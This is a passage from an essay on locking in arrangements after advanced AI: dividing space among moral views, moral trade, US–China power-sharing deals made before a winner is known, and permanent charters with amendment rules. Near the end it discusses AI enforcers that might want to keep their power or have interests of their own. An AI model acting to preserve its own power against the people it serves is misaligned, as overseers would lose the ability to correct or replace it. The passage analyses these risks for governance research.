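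| Rule | How this division compares with the four original options |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | wins, with 38 against 45 for Procedure |
| Maximin | wins narrowly, with 52 against 50 for Ban |
| Robust satisficing, bar of 50 | ties with Ban |
| Expected score, equal credences | 57, against 68 for Procedure |
| Gamma-maximin, credences from 0.2 to 0.6 | 55, against 60 for Ban |
| Maximality and E-admissibility, same credences | forbidden, because Procedure always has a higher expected score |

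The division does better under minimax regret and maximin because mixing the regions removes the worst losses on each view. It has no such advantage under expected score, because an average over regions is never higher than the score of the best region. If five sevenths of space followed Procedure and two sevenths followed Ban, the largest regret would be only 32, which is lower than when each region is assigned to a moral view.

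Averaging scores over regions favors the division. If the division's score under suffering first depended only on its worst region, the One goal region would lower that score to 0 and raise the largest regret to 90. Supporters of self-government might also give less than full credit to a region run as Wait, because its residents could never renegotiate its boundaries.

### Moral trade

Bargaining between regions might solve part of this problem. Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for deals that people with different moral views each consider an improvement. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the idea with a donor who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out and the result scores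 0 on both theories. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, and giving all the money to nets scores 3 on each. Kaczmarek and colleagues' bargaining theory recommends the nets.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's bargaining solution, with resources split proportionally if no agreement is reached. Lloyd explains that if disagreement instead led to a lottery for control of all the resources, a bargainer representing a risk-averse theory would accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing. In his example, a risk-averse theory with 60% credence gets only half the money.

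Trade can help even if the regions don't affect each other. Suppose three views with equal stakes each have a third of the resources, so that each reaches a third of its highest possible score. If every view rates some shared use of resources at 40% of its favourite use, they would all gain by adopting the shared use everywhere. Minimax regret also selects this use, without any bargaining. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found that the rule may likewise assign everyone the same medical or social treatment when three or more are worth considering.

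However, the terms of a trade may be harsh for people who care about what happens in other regions. Suppose supporters of total welfare and supporters of suffering first each hold half of space. Supporters of total welfare get 1 unit of value from each unit of resources if they permit some agony and 0.95 if they don't, so they would break even on avoiding agony if they received about 2.6% of all resources. Suppose also that supporters of suffering first consider each unit of resources used with agony as bad as a unit in their own region is good. They would then be willing to give up almost their entire half to prevent the agony. Under Nash's method, they would give up about 26% of all resources, which is more than half of what they own. If they considered the agony twice as bad, the method would require them to hand over everything.

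In a similar case in Lloyd's paper, one theory stands to lose heavily if the other receives more money later, which has a 20% chance of happening. Under the contract that Lloyd's method selects, the first theory's whole present budget goes to the other's priority, and in return the other must cut its harmful spending by about half. Both do better in expectation than they would without the contract, but the theory that would suffer the harm pays to limit it.

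Payments like these also create a reason to make threats. Supporters of total welfare could announce plans for more agony than their goals required, then demand more in return for canceling them. Both sides would still be better off than if the threat were carried out, so mutual benefit is not enough to make a trade fair. One remedy is to attach a ban on extreme suffering to every share from the start. In the example, supporters of total welfare would lose 5% of the value of their region, and supporters of suffering first would keep their half. But the regions would then need a common enforcer, with the dangers that a permanent ban already faces.

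Contracts also need enforcement. Lloyd stipulates that the theories' representatives expect future contracts to be fully enforced, but real regions would have to enforce them themselves, and a region with far greater military power could break its promises or seize its neighbours' resources. Giving each region an equal share of matter might not prevent this, because a region that spent everything on happy lives would be weaker than one that spent heavily on weapons.

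### Nearby and distant space

Another way to divide space is by distance. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that present human values could govern the solar system and some surrounding space, while AI systems use distant resources to produce as much value as possible. He argues that ordinary morality mostly concerns what happens near Earth, and that people who care little about the distant future have less reason to want resources that would take a very long time to reach.

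This division could satisfy both views far better than equal shares if the resources they require differ as much as he supposes. If 1% of resources fully satisfied present human values, the remaining 99% could go to total welfare, which would lose only 1 point out of 100. Lloyd gives a similar example with two equally credible theories and two spending decisions, where a different decision matters most under each theory. Splitting both budgets equally gives each theory a score of 750. Letting each theory determine the decision that matters most under it gives both a score of 1,100.

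To reach such a deal, the parties have to negotiate both decisions together. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining can give different answers depending on whether people treat two choices as one problem or two. If people bargained over nearby space and then separately over distant space, they might split each in half and miss the gain. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply to this objection that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on at the time. A civilization dividing all of space at once could presumably decide on both regions together, but its plan would have to cover places and beings it knew almost nothing about.

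Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ordinary morality would object to some distant uses, such as giant torture chambers. He also grants that people might be horrified if the best use of distant space resembled the repugnant conclusion, a world of vastly many lives barely worth living. His proposal thus depends on ordinary morality being nearly indifferent to other distant uses. Under suffering first, distance makes no difference, so the 99% of resources outside its control would matter as much as the rest.

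Dividing by distance also doesn't settle what maximal value is, so people with rival theories of population ethics would still disagree about the distant region. The beings who lived there, perhaps nearly all the beings who ever live, would have had no say in its purpose. People who value self-government would object to that more strongly than to the loss of distant matter. Finally, the people near Earth would depend on much richer neighbours to respect the boundary, unless defence turned out to be far easier than attack.

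### What later people could change

The effect of a permanent division depends on whether each share belongs to a moral theory or to a group of people. If a charter permanently dedicates each region to one theory's aim, the result is three smaller versions of One goal, and residents can change only how they pursue it. If the charter gives each region to its residents instead, they can change their minds about ethics, and the region may stop representing the view that justified its share, even though its borders stay fixed.

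In both cases, nobody could change the size of a share without its owner's consent. Suppose eight long-run arrangements are acceptable, and three of them keep the chosen boundaries and differ only in how people run the regions. If residents can choose among those three, retained choice is 3/8. If voluntary trades of territory make two more arrangements possible, it rises to 5/8. The remaining three might require a larger transfer than any owner would accept.

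A moral view that people discover after the division would have no share. The founders could set aside a reserve for such a view by treating it as a fourth view with an equal stake. Minimax regret would then give each known view 25% instead of 33% and put the remaining 25% in the reserve. Someone would have to guard the reserve and eventually decide which new view deserved it, so part of the division would remain unsettled.

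## A power-sharing agreement made before the winner is known

Once one party can seize all the resources, it has no selfish reason to offer the others a share. Rivals might agree to share earlier, while none of them knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only during that period, so people who put off every permanent decision until they know more would lose the chance to make them.

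### Insurance between rivals

A homeowner and an insurer can both improve their prospects by signing a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not after. Rivals can insure each other in the same way by agreeing to share resources before they know who will win. In one of Forethought's examples, two parties face two equally likely futures. In each future, one party will have 100 units of resources and the other 25, but neither knows which it will be. Each values resources at their square root, so extra units matter less to a party that already has many. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to share equally in either case, each gets 62.5 units, worth about 7.9. The total is 125 units with or without a deal, so the whole gain comes from removing risk.

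The larger example is a race between the US and China for a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose one state's preferred outcomes on all others indefinitely. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds 1 to their value. At even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split guarantees each government 5,000 units, worth 3.70.

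If the US has a chance p of winning, racing is worth 4p to the US and 4(1 − p) to China. Both prefer the equal split when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range they could still agree on unequal shares, but at p = 0.99 the US would want at least 91% of the resources and China would accept as little as about 0.01%.

Forethought assumes that the two governments agree on p, but the result holds even if both are quite overconfident. Each could put its own chance of winning at 0.9 and still prefer half. If each put it at 0.95, each would demand about 63%, and no split would satisfy both.

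Forethought does not apply the robust rules to this example, but their results are easy to work out if the only options are racing and an equal split. In base-10 log units, the split's lowest value is 3.70 and racing's is 0, so maximin chooses the split. Minimax regret does too, because the split's largest regret is 0.30, for a side that would have won, while racing's is 3.70, for a side that loses. If both governments' credal sets contain only probabilities of winning between 0.08 and 0.92, every distribution favours the split, so maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin all reject racing. Robust satisficing also supports the split unless a government's threshold is above 5,000 units, in which case only winning the race is good enough.

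Minimax regret sets the threshold for accepting a share too low here, because it leaves out the odds of winning. If the alternative to racing is a share x, a side's largest regret is −log<sub>10</sub> x if it accepts and 4 + log<sub>10</sub> x if it races. Under this rule, each side should therefore accept any share above 1%, even if it is 99% sure of winning. A government with a commanding lead would have good reason not to follow the rule.

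### How much depends on risk aversion

Few gambles look attractive on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what happens if the governments value resources differently. Each row has its own unit, so regrets can be compared only within a row.

| Value of resources | Equal split's largest regret | Racing's largest regret | US chance of winning at which both prefer the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm | 0.30 | 3.70 | about 0.08 to 0.92 |
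| Square root | 29.3 | 69.7 | about 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Linear | 5,000 | 4,999 | none |

If value is linear, 5,000 guaranteed units are worth the same as an even chance of 10,000. Racing comes out very slightly ahead because the loser still keeps 1 unit. Maximin still favors the split, but expected value and minimax regret give no reason to sign. Governments that mainly want security and comfort for their citizens may be closer to the first row, while a government that wants as much of the universe as possible to follow its ideology is closer to the last.

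The result also depends on the loser keeping only one unit. If the winner took 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, two governments with logarithmic values would both prefer the equal split only when p was between about 0.27 and 0.73.

Racing may carry risks that the example leaves out. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that fear of American dominance could tempt a rival into preventive war. Suppose racing carried a 10% chance of a disaster that left both sides with 1 unit. Even governments with linear values would then both prefer the equal split if p, the US chance of winning without a disaster, was between about 0.44 and 0.56. But Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, since the leader would have to make the expected harm from retaliation tolerable. If nobody can win decisively, racing might leave both sides with roughly what the agreement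 would have given them.

### The argument for agreeing early

Forethought measures the gain from an agreement by its surplus, the units left over after each side gets just enough to make signing as good as racing. At even odds, each side needs 100 units, so the surplus is 9,800. It falls to 6,016 at p = 0.9 and to 879 at p = 0.99.

Forethought proves that, from any starting odds, delay cannot raise the expected surplus, even though the side that is behind may hope for its luck to change. Suppose p is 0.8 and new information will move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average stays at 0.8 because both sides would already have included any foreseeable change in their estimate. The surplus is about 8,409 now and will be either 9,353 or 6,016 after the news, for an average of 7,685. The leader may still want to wait, since its prospects from racing improve on average as the uncertainty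 resolves. But the other side can offer it a larger share for signing now, and both can still be better off.

The proof covers only information about who will win, but waiting might also lead to better ways to enforce an agreement. In this example, if a failed agreement returned both sides to the race, raising the chance that the agreement held from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth more than the surplus lost by waiting. People could also use the time to learn what the resources are worth and how best to use them.

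### Rival moral views and people who never signed

An agreement can benefit both governments without being good on every moral view. Forethought gives two impartial reasons to want an agreement. First, a single autocrat could impose parochial values on everyone, with no way to leave, whereas two systems would allow comparison and healthy competition. Second, two systems could make moral trades.

These reasons carry different weight on the three views. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a world run by one power scores 80 on total welfare, a world run by the other scores 20, and nobody knows which power is better. At even odds, the race has an expected score of 50, and an equal split scores 50 for certain. The largest possible regret is 30 for both. Only a rule that ranks options by their worst case, such as maximin, favors the split.

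Under suffering first, the race might even rank above the split. If one power would forbid extreme suffering and the other would permit it, the race scores 90 if the first wins and 10 if the second wins. The split scores 50 if its score is the average of the two halves. If the worst region determines the score, the split scores 10, so the race does at least as well whoever wins. Supporters of self-government would probably prefer two rulers to one, but they would object that two governments had permanently divided what belonged to everyone.

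Forethought's basic argument for early deals is that they improve every party's prospects and hurt nobody else. This argument is hard to accept when the parties are dividing most of the resources anyone will ever have. A country with no chance of winning the race would expect 1 unit without an agreement, so self-interested signatories need to offer it almost nothing. The same is true of future people and digital minds, who cannot race at all.

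Governments with logarithmic values would lose little by including everyone else. If the US and China took 2,500 units each and left 5,000 for the others, each government would have a value of 3.40, still far above the 2 it could expect from racing at even odds. But the insurance argument doesn't require them to do this.

Other states want a say in international decisions about AI. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to reach a pact on common standards, and one person familiar with the plan called the pact a potential victory for middle powers, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico. After the presidents of the US, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's ambassador to Washington denied that the meeting was a return to "major-power co-governance", according to TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward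 new model*.

### Deals about future wealth and about ethics

Power-sharing agreements concern who gets the larger share. Forethought also discusses deals about how much there will be to share, using examples with individuals. In one, Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Annie doesn't mind risk, while Bob values resources logarithmically. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the rich future and she gives him 8 in the poor one, her expected resources rise from 55 to 66 units. Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of about 31.6 guaranteed units to about 35.5.

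The remaining kind of deal depends on the answer to a moral or theoretical question. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that totalism is correct, and that each unit of resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben has no strong moral view. Each starts with 50 units either way. Ben promises Ava all his units if totalism turns out to be correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. Ben's expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040.

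Ava cannot do much better with Ben, because she already gets everything he has in the case she cares about. In a large market of people who didn't share her moral motivation, she could multiply her impact by about 9. The multiple cannot exceed 10, the inverse of the 10% probability, however high the moral stakes are. Other people who share Ava's values would also benefit from her deal, so Forethought thinks the deal's impartial value could greatly exceed the private gains.

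Ava and Ben need someone to declare who won. Forethought suggests that they choose a future AI model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the wording of the question and the date, and require the model to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour. The model could rule in favour of either of them or cancel the deal. They would have to negotiate the choice of model and the question.

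The arbiter's accuracy matters more to Ben than to Ava. If it is wrong more than about 1% of the time, Ben loses by accepting the deal in exchange for 6 units, because he loses everything when it falsely announces that totalism is correct. With an error rate of 20%, he would need about 18 units, and Ava would still gain. People can therefore still make such deals with an imperfect arbiter, but they can set fair terms only if they know roughly how often it errs on moral questions, which is as hard to check here as it is under delegation.

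Private deals also depend on how people come to own the new resources. In the early 20th century nobody could own part of the radio spectrum, but the first American spectrum auction later raised more than $600 million. If governments auctioned space resources, people could bet their present wealth and leave it with a third party until the outcome was known. If governments handed them out as a windfall, people would have to promise income they did not yet have, and Forethought doubts that common-law courts would enforce those promises. If nobody could sell the resources at all, people could trade only political influence.

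### Holding the winner to its promise

No court can enforce a resource-sharing treaty between governments. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. An agreement about a decisive advantage is especially likely to be broken, because a side that gains the advantage has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation.

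Patell and Guest analyse a related promise, in which the US would pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They describe two obstacles. Penalties that look large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was ready to break its word. Even a sincere government may change, because new leaders take over or power alters the old ones. Patell and Guest think it will be hard to overcome these problems with penalties alone. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the US to break the promise.

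Forethought has several proposals that it thinks could work together. In one, the two sides would grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This would work only if each side could observe the other's capabilities, neither could gain a decisive advantage in a single move, and both cared enough about future cooperation. Nuclear treaties such as SALT and START also relied on mutual verification, but a government might be able to build the crucial AI technologies in secret.

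Each side could also give AI systems the authority to punish violations, including violations by the government that built them. The other side would have to verify that the systems did this. More ambitiously, the two could jointly build an AI-controlled military that enforced the treaty against both. Historically, any enforcer strong enough to be credible would also have been the most valuable thing anyone could capture. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to check, but nobody has tested this. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, though it is more hopeful than not.

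The agreement can be worth signing even if the rival might break it. Suppose that a government whose rival cheats always ends up with 1 unit. With logarithmic values and even odds, signing is still better than racing if the chance of betrayal is below about 46%. For a government with a 0.9 chance of winning, that chance must be below 3%, so the leader needs much stronger guarantees than its rival. If betrayal counts as a separate possibility, minimax regret recommends racing however unlikely betrayal is. This is because a side that signs and is betrayed, when it would have won the race, has a regret of 4, while the most regret it risks by racing is 3.70.

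### Deciding before being wise enough

Even an enforceable agreement might be a mistake. Forethought worries about people who later realize that their reasoning was poor from the start. Regret at losing is not itself an objection, since every wager has a loser who would prefer not to have made it. Someone might sell a claim to distant resources because they have no use for them, then discover moral purposes that require them. Uninformed people may also sell for too little. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

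One safeguard would be to let people sign only if they showed that they understood the stakes. Such a test might protect individuals, but it is unclear who would examine a government. Another safeguard is to void agreements that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. Future courts or AI judges could apply broader grounds, but they would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck. In an agreement between great powers, the winner might also use a broad right to void the agreement as an excuse to keep everything.

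Forethought thinks a cap may be more robust. Society could forbid anyone to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The proposal is for individuals, but it would also work well for the two governments. If the winner had to hand over 10% of its 10,000 units, it would keep 9,000 and the loser would have about 1,000. If each government has logarithmic values and an even chance of winning, this is as good for it as about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for racing and 5,000 for the full split. A cap therefore preserves much of the insurance, but it does far less to prevent concentrated power, because the winner still controls 90% of the resources.

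Forethought also suggests that early agreements could settle who owns resources without settling how the owners use them. This would leave more for later people to decide. Suppose that three of eight acceptable long-run arrangements require either a single world authority or shares for many peoples. A permanent two-way split rules out those three, so its retained choice is 5/8 if both halves remain free to change their aims. If the treaty also fixed each government's present ideology, only one of the eight might remain.

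### What the US and China have discussed

Published accounts of the talks up to early December 2026 mention no plan to share future resources. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

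Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

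A treaty to divide future resources would go far beyond this. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead and that experts did not expect the governments to discuss even technological cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Forethought's model, uncertainty about who will win makes an agreement worth signing, but McGuire said that such close competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

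## Fixing only how later decisions are made

Procedure fixes no final goal, but its charter makes three things permanent. The charter protects deliberation by forbidding anyone to censor arguments or stop moral inquiry. It disperses power so that no person, faction or AI system can control the armed forces, the courts and the vote count at once. It also sets out who may amend it and how much support they need. Later people decide everything else, including whether to forbid extreme suffering. Finnveden and colleagues expect that some groups will be too unsure of their values to fix a goal, but may still want stable conditions for deliberation that only the results of that deliberation can change.

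### Everyone's second choice

In the shared table of invented scores, Procedure comes second on every moral view. Minimax regret selects it because its largest regret, 45, is lower than Ban's 50 or any other option's. A high satisficing threshold rejects it because it does not come first on any view.

Which rule seems right to a founder may depend on how they feel about a merely decent future. Coming second on every view will appeal to founders who mainly fear a terrible result on some view, but not to those who think settling for Procedure's 75 out of 100 on total welfare for a trillion years would be a tragedy.

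Procedure scores lowest on suffering first, at 45, and that score depends on what later voters do. If the score is 80 when they forbid extreme suffering and 10 when they permit it, as assumed earlier, Procedure beats Ban under minimax regret only if there is more than about a 43% chance that they forbid it.

### Whether a procedure can be neutral

The charter's details affect which moral views win, even though it doesn't mention any of them. Suppose 60% of voters want to forbid a business that runs digital minds that suffer. They succeed under majority rule but fail under a two-thirds rule, so the two-thirds rule favours whoever prefers the existing law. If the law permits whatever voters have not forbidden, people who put preventing suffering first need two-thirds of the vote to change it. If the law instead forbids new kinds of minds until voters approve them, people who want to maximise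 total welfare need the two-thirds.

Protected rights have the same effect. A right against torture puts a limited version of Ban into the charter. A right to create as many minds as one can afford would suit many supporters of total welfare but alarm supporters of suffering first. If the charter includes neither right, the majority decides and may oppress a minority.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows how hard it is to make even a mathematical rule neutral. It proposes an objective for an AI system that tries to preserve people's power to attain many possible goals, without forming beliefs about what they want. A person who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log<sub>2</sub> k bits of power. The objective considers only humans and weights all their goals equally, so the ability to cause agony counts as much as the ability to relieve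 it.

Their formula also penalizes inequality in power. If person h has I<sub>h</sub> bits of power and the inequality-aversion parameter is 1, the power of the whole group is −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−I<sub>h</sub></sup>. Two people who can each attain 4 goals have 2 bits each, and the group scores 1. If one can attain 16 goals and the other only 1, they still have 4 bits between them, but the group scores about −0.09. Adding a third person who can attain 4 goals to the first pair lowers the group's score from 1 to about 0.42, although nobody has lost any power. Supporters of total welfare would object to a rule under which adding a capable person lowers the score. Heitzig and Potham state their assumptions as axioms, so critics can at least see where the rule favors one moral view over another.

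Digital minds are a harder test because the charter has to specify whether they can vote. If each has one vote, anyone who can run 11 billion copies of a loyal mind can outvote 10 billion humans. Even without fraud, the rule would favor moral views whose supporters create more minds. Supporters of total welfare have reason to create many happy minds, and each one that shares its creators' outlook adds a vote for total welfare. Supporters of suffering first have reason to be cautious about creating minds, so their share of the electorate would shrink.

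Excluding digital minds has the opposite bias, and it could leave most of the population without a vote. Founders could compromise by giving one vote to each family of copies, or a fixed share of seats to digital minds as a group. But then they would have to decide how different two copies must be to count separately, or how large the share should be, and neither question seems to have a neutral answer.

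A more realistic aim is a membership rule that later people can correct. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) describes how Norway did this. Its constitution of 1814 gave the vote only to property holders and civil servants. Amendments extended it to taxpayers in 1884, to most men over 25 in 1898, to tax-paying women in 1907 and to everyone over 25 in 1913. Each time in those 99 years, the people who already had political power had to agree to share it. Humans might be less willing to share power with digital minds, which could outnumber them very quickly.

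### Whether the amendment rule may amend itself

Suppose the charter allows two thirds of voters to amend it, and two thirds vote to require nine tenths for future amendments. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it. If the old rule is still valid, two thirds can still amend the charter. If it isn't, it is hard to see what makes the new rule valid. One solution is to read the old rule as applying only until voters use it to replace it. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether founders should allow such votes.

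If the amendment rule can be used to change itself, a temporary two-thirds majority could pass the laws it wanted and then require unanimity to change them. It could also lower the requirement to a simple majority, which might then abolish elections. Either way, Procedure could become One goal after a few votes. If the rule cannot be used to change itself, everyone is bound by the founders' guess about how hard amendment should be, even if that guess turns out to be absurd.

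A partial remedy is to make any change to the required majority pass under both the old rule and the new one. Two thirds of voters could not then impose a nine-tenths rule, because they would need nine tenths to adopt it. This stops a faction from demanding more support from its opponents than it has itself, but it does not stop nine tenths of one generation from binding the next. To prevent that, the charter would need a permanent rule against other permanent commitments. Finnveden and colleagues mention a similar suggestion from *The Precipice*, to lock in the minimization of lock-in. Even this rule strictly violates self-government, but supporters of self-government should find it easier to accept than most permanent rules, since it takes from later people only the power to bind others.

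The answer affects how much choice remains. Suppose one of eight acceptable long-run arrangements needs a single permanent ruler. If the charter disperses power forever, that arrangement is impossible and retained choice is 7/8. If voters can amend every part of the charter, retained choice starts at 8/8, but one determined majority could reduce it to 1/8.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions already put certain clauses beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* protects the principle that human dignity is inviolable, along with basic principles of the state such as democracy. The article does not list itself among the things it protects, so a very literal reader could conclude that parliament may repeal it first and then change the principles it protected. That reading would make the article pointless, which is a good reason to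 reject it, but founders who relied on AI enforcement should close such gaps explicitly.

The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* compares the two limits of this kind in the original US Constitution. The first was absolute but temporary, and blocked any amendment before 1808 that would have allowed a ban on importing slaves. The second is permanent and prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. An annotated edition of the Constitution from GPO (2022), the US government's publishing office, notes that scholars have debated the effect of these limits.

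In March 1861 Congress proposed another limit, which was never ratified. It would have barred any amendment that gave Congress power to abolish slavery within a state (the text is in Macmillan's *Amendments to the Constitution with Annotations*). So two of these three American limits were meant to protect slavery or the slave trade. Three cases are weak evidence, but people have most reason to entrench a practice when they expect others to attack it, and the attackers may be right.

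Norway's constitution forbids amendments that would alter its "spirit". According to Ginsburg and Melton, Norwegians have nevertheless made 316 amendments and gradually turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system. This vague clause seems to have restrained them very little, which probably left them better off.

### How long constitutions last

No written constitution has lasted long enough to test a permanent procedure. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers independent states from 1789 to 2006. Of 792 constitutions, 192 were still in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years, and an estimated 19% survive to age 50. Ginsburg and Melton later put the average at 19 years and found that 14 of more than 900 constitutions had reached age 100. At 25 years per generation, 100 generations would take 2,500 years, more than ten times as long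 as the US Constitution has lasted.

Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution's procedure made it to amend, after adjusting for influences such as political crises and national wealth. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer when courts had the power to reinterpret the text and, in democracies, when the public ratified them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) also attributes endurance to flexibility, specific wording and the inclusion of many groups.

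These are correlations, and countries whose politicians trust one another may both write more flexible constitutions and keep them longer. A constitution can also survive while most of its content changes. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution through amendments, though this seems to be unusual. Across 92 features, the correlation between constitutions before and after a year of amendments was 0.98, compared with 0.53 between replaced constitutions and their replacements.

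### What AI enforcement would change

Elkins and colleagues think the main danger to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. A court can enforce a contract, but no outside power can enforce a constitution. It depends on citizens and officials who will resist a violation only if they expect others to join them. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from seeking re-election in 1938, but in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. AI systems that controlled the armed forces and were loyal to the constitution could have stopped him.

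They would also have stopped people with better reasons. The national government could not raise taxes under the Articles of Confederation, and the framers of the US Constitution ignored the Articles' amendment procedure when they replaced them. Elkins and colleagues theorize that rigid constitutions do not last as long because leaders who cannot amend them bypass them. If AI enforcement made bypassing the rules impossible, a rigid charter and its mistakes might last as long as a flexible charter. The historical record would then give founders no reason to expect a bad charter to collapse eventually.

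Finnveden and colleagues point out that such an institution's aims could conflict. It might want to keep its power, obey a population, and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If the population comes to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up one of these aims. Under Procedure, this would happen if 95% of people wanted to replace the charter in a way the charter forbade. The founders would have to tell the enforcers in advance whether to obey the people or the charter.

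The stored AI systems that Finnveden and colleagues propose would also change how rules are interpreted. Human judges gradually absorb the attitudes of their own time, but these systems would keep the founders' understanding of a phrase such as "preserving democracy". If such a system had been stored in 1814, it might have ruled that letting women vote violated the spirit of Norway's constitution.

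The enforcers might also have interests of their own. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems could be seriously wrong if those systems matter morally. If the enforcers could vote, they would help decide how much power they had, and whoever controlled the resets could control their opinions. If they could not vote, the charter would rely on them to protect self-government while denying it to them.

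### Review and expiry dates

Zachary Elkins told the Illinois News Bureau that Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often because the dead should not rule the living. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless people renew it. A review clause keeps the rule in force unless people change it. If both renewal and change need two thirds of the vote, slightly more than a third of voters can end the rule under a sunset clause or preserve it under a review clause.

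The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought says the signatories included this provision partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and that it arguably made the treaty feasible. Founders of a permanent charter would know far less about what they were giving away, so a review date might also make it easier for them to agree.

Forethought warns that a party that has grown stronger by the review date can demand better terms. If the parties expect this, they may compete for strength beforehand, and the agreement may fall apart. Reviews therefore seem safer for some parts of a charter than for others. Founders have good reason to schedule a review of the rules on digital voters, because they know so little about digital minds. But scheduling a review of how power is dispersed would give factions a deadline to prepare for.

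### How hard amendment should be

The founders also have to decide how much support an amendment needs. Suppose a low threshold gives each generation a 1% chance of passing a disastrous, irreversible amendment. Over 100 generations, the chance of at least one such amendment is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A higher threshold that cuts the chance to 0.1% per generation lowers the total to about 10%.

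But the stricter rule also blocks good amendments. If it cuts the chance of passing a needed reform to the charter from 5% to 0.5% per generation, the chance that the reform ever passes falls from about 99% to 39%. All these totals assume that the chances stay the same and that each generation's result is independent of the others.

To see how the decision rules handle this trade-off, suppose one moral view scores the charter 100 if the disaster never happens and 0 if it does, while another scores it 100 if the reform eventually passes and 0 if it never does. The strict rule's expected score is about 90 on the first view and 39 on the second, and the easy rule's is about 37 and 99. With equal credence in each view, the overall expected score is 65 for the strict rule and 68 for the easy rule. If the founders can also choose any rule in between, and each step changes the chances of disaster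 and reform in the same proportion, the highest expected score is about 77, which comes from a 0.4% chance of disaster and a 2% chance of reform per generation.

| Rule | Chance of disaster per generation | Total chance of disaster | Total chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, equal credences | 0.4% | 33% | 87% |
| Minimax regret, maximin and gamma-maximin | about 0.28% | 24% | 75% |
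| Robust satisficing, bar of 70 on both views | 0.24% to 0.36% | 21% to 30% | 70% to 83% |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | 0.19% to 0.61% | 17% to 46% | 62% to 95% |

In the table's credal set, the credence in each view ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Minimax regret and maximin almost agree because the founders could score close to 100 on either view if they considered it alone. Robust satisficing leaves the founders some freedom if the bar is 70. If it is 80, no amendment rule meets the bar on both views, and the founders have to decide which view the rule will fall short on.

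Expected score recommends forbidding amendment altogether if the credence in the view that fears disaster is at least five sixths. Maximin recommends the same at any credence if the founders treat each outcome as a separate state, instead of averaging the outcomes, and consider the disaster worse than the missed reform.

Founders may be able to avoid much of the trade-off, because a hurdle need not block good and bad amendments equally. In Norway, an amendment proposed in one parliament needs a two-thirds vote in a later one, after a general election. This should work well if disastrous amendments come from brief panics and needed reforms have lasting support. Suppose the delay stops nine in ten disastrous amendments but only one in five needed reforms. The total chance of disaster is still about 10%, but the chance of reform is 98% instead of 39%.

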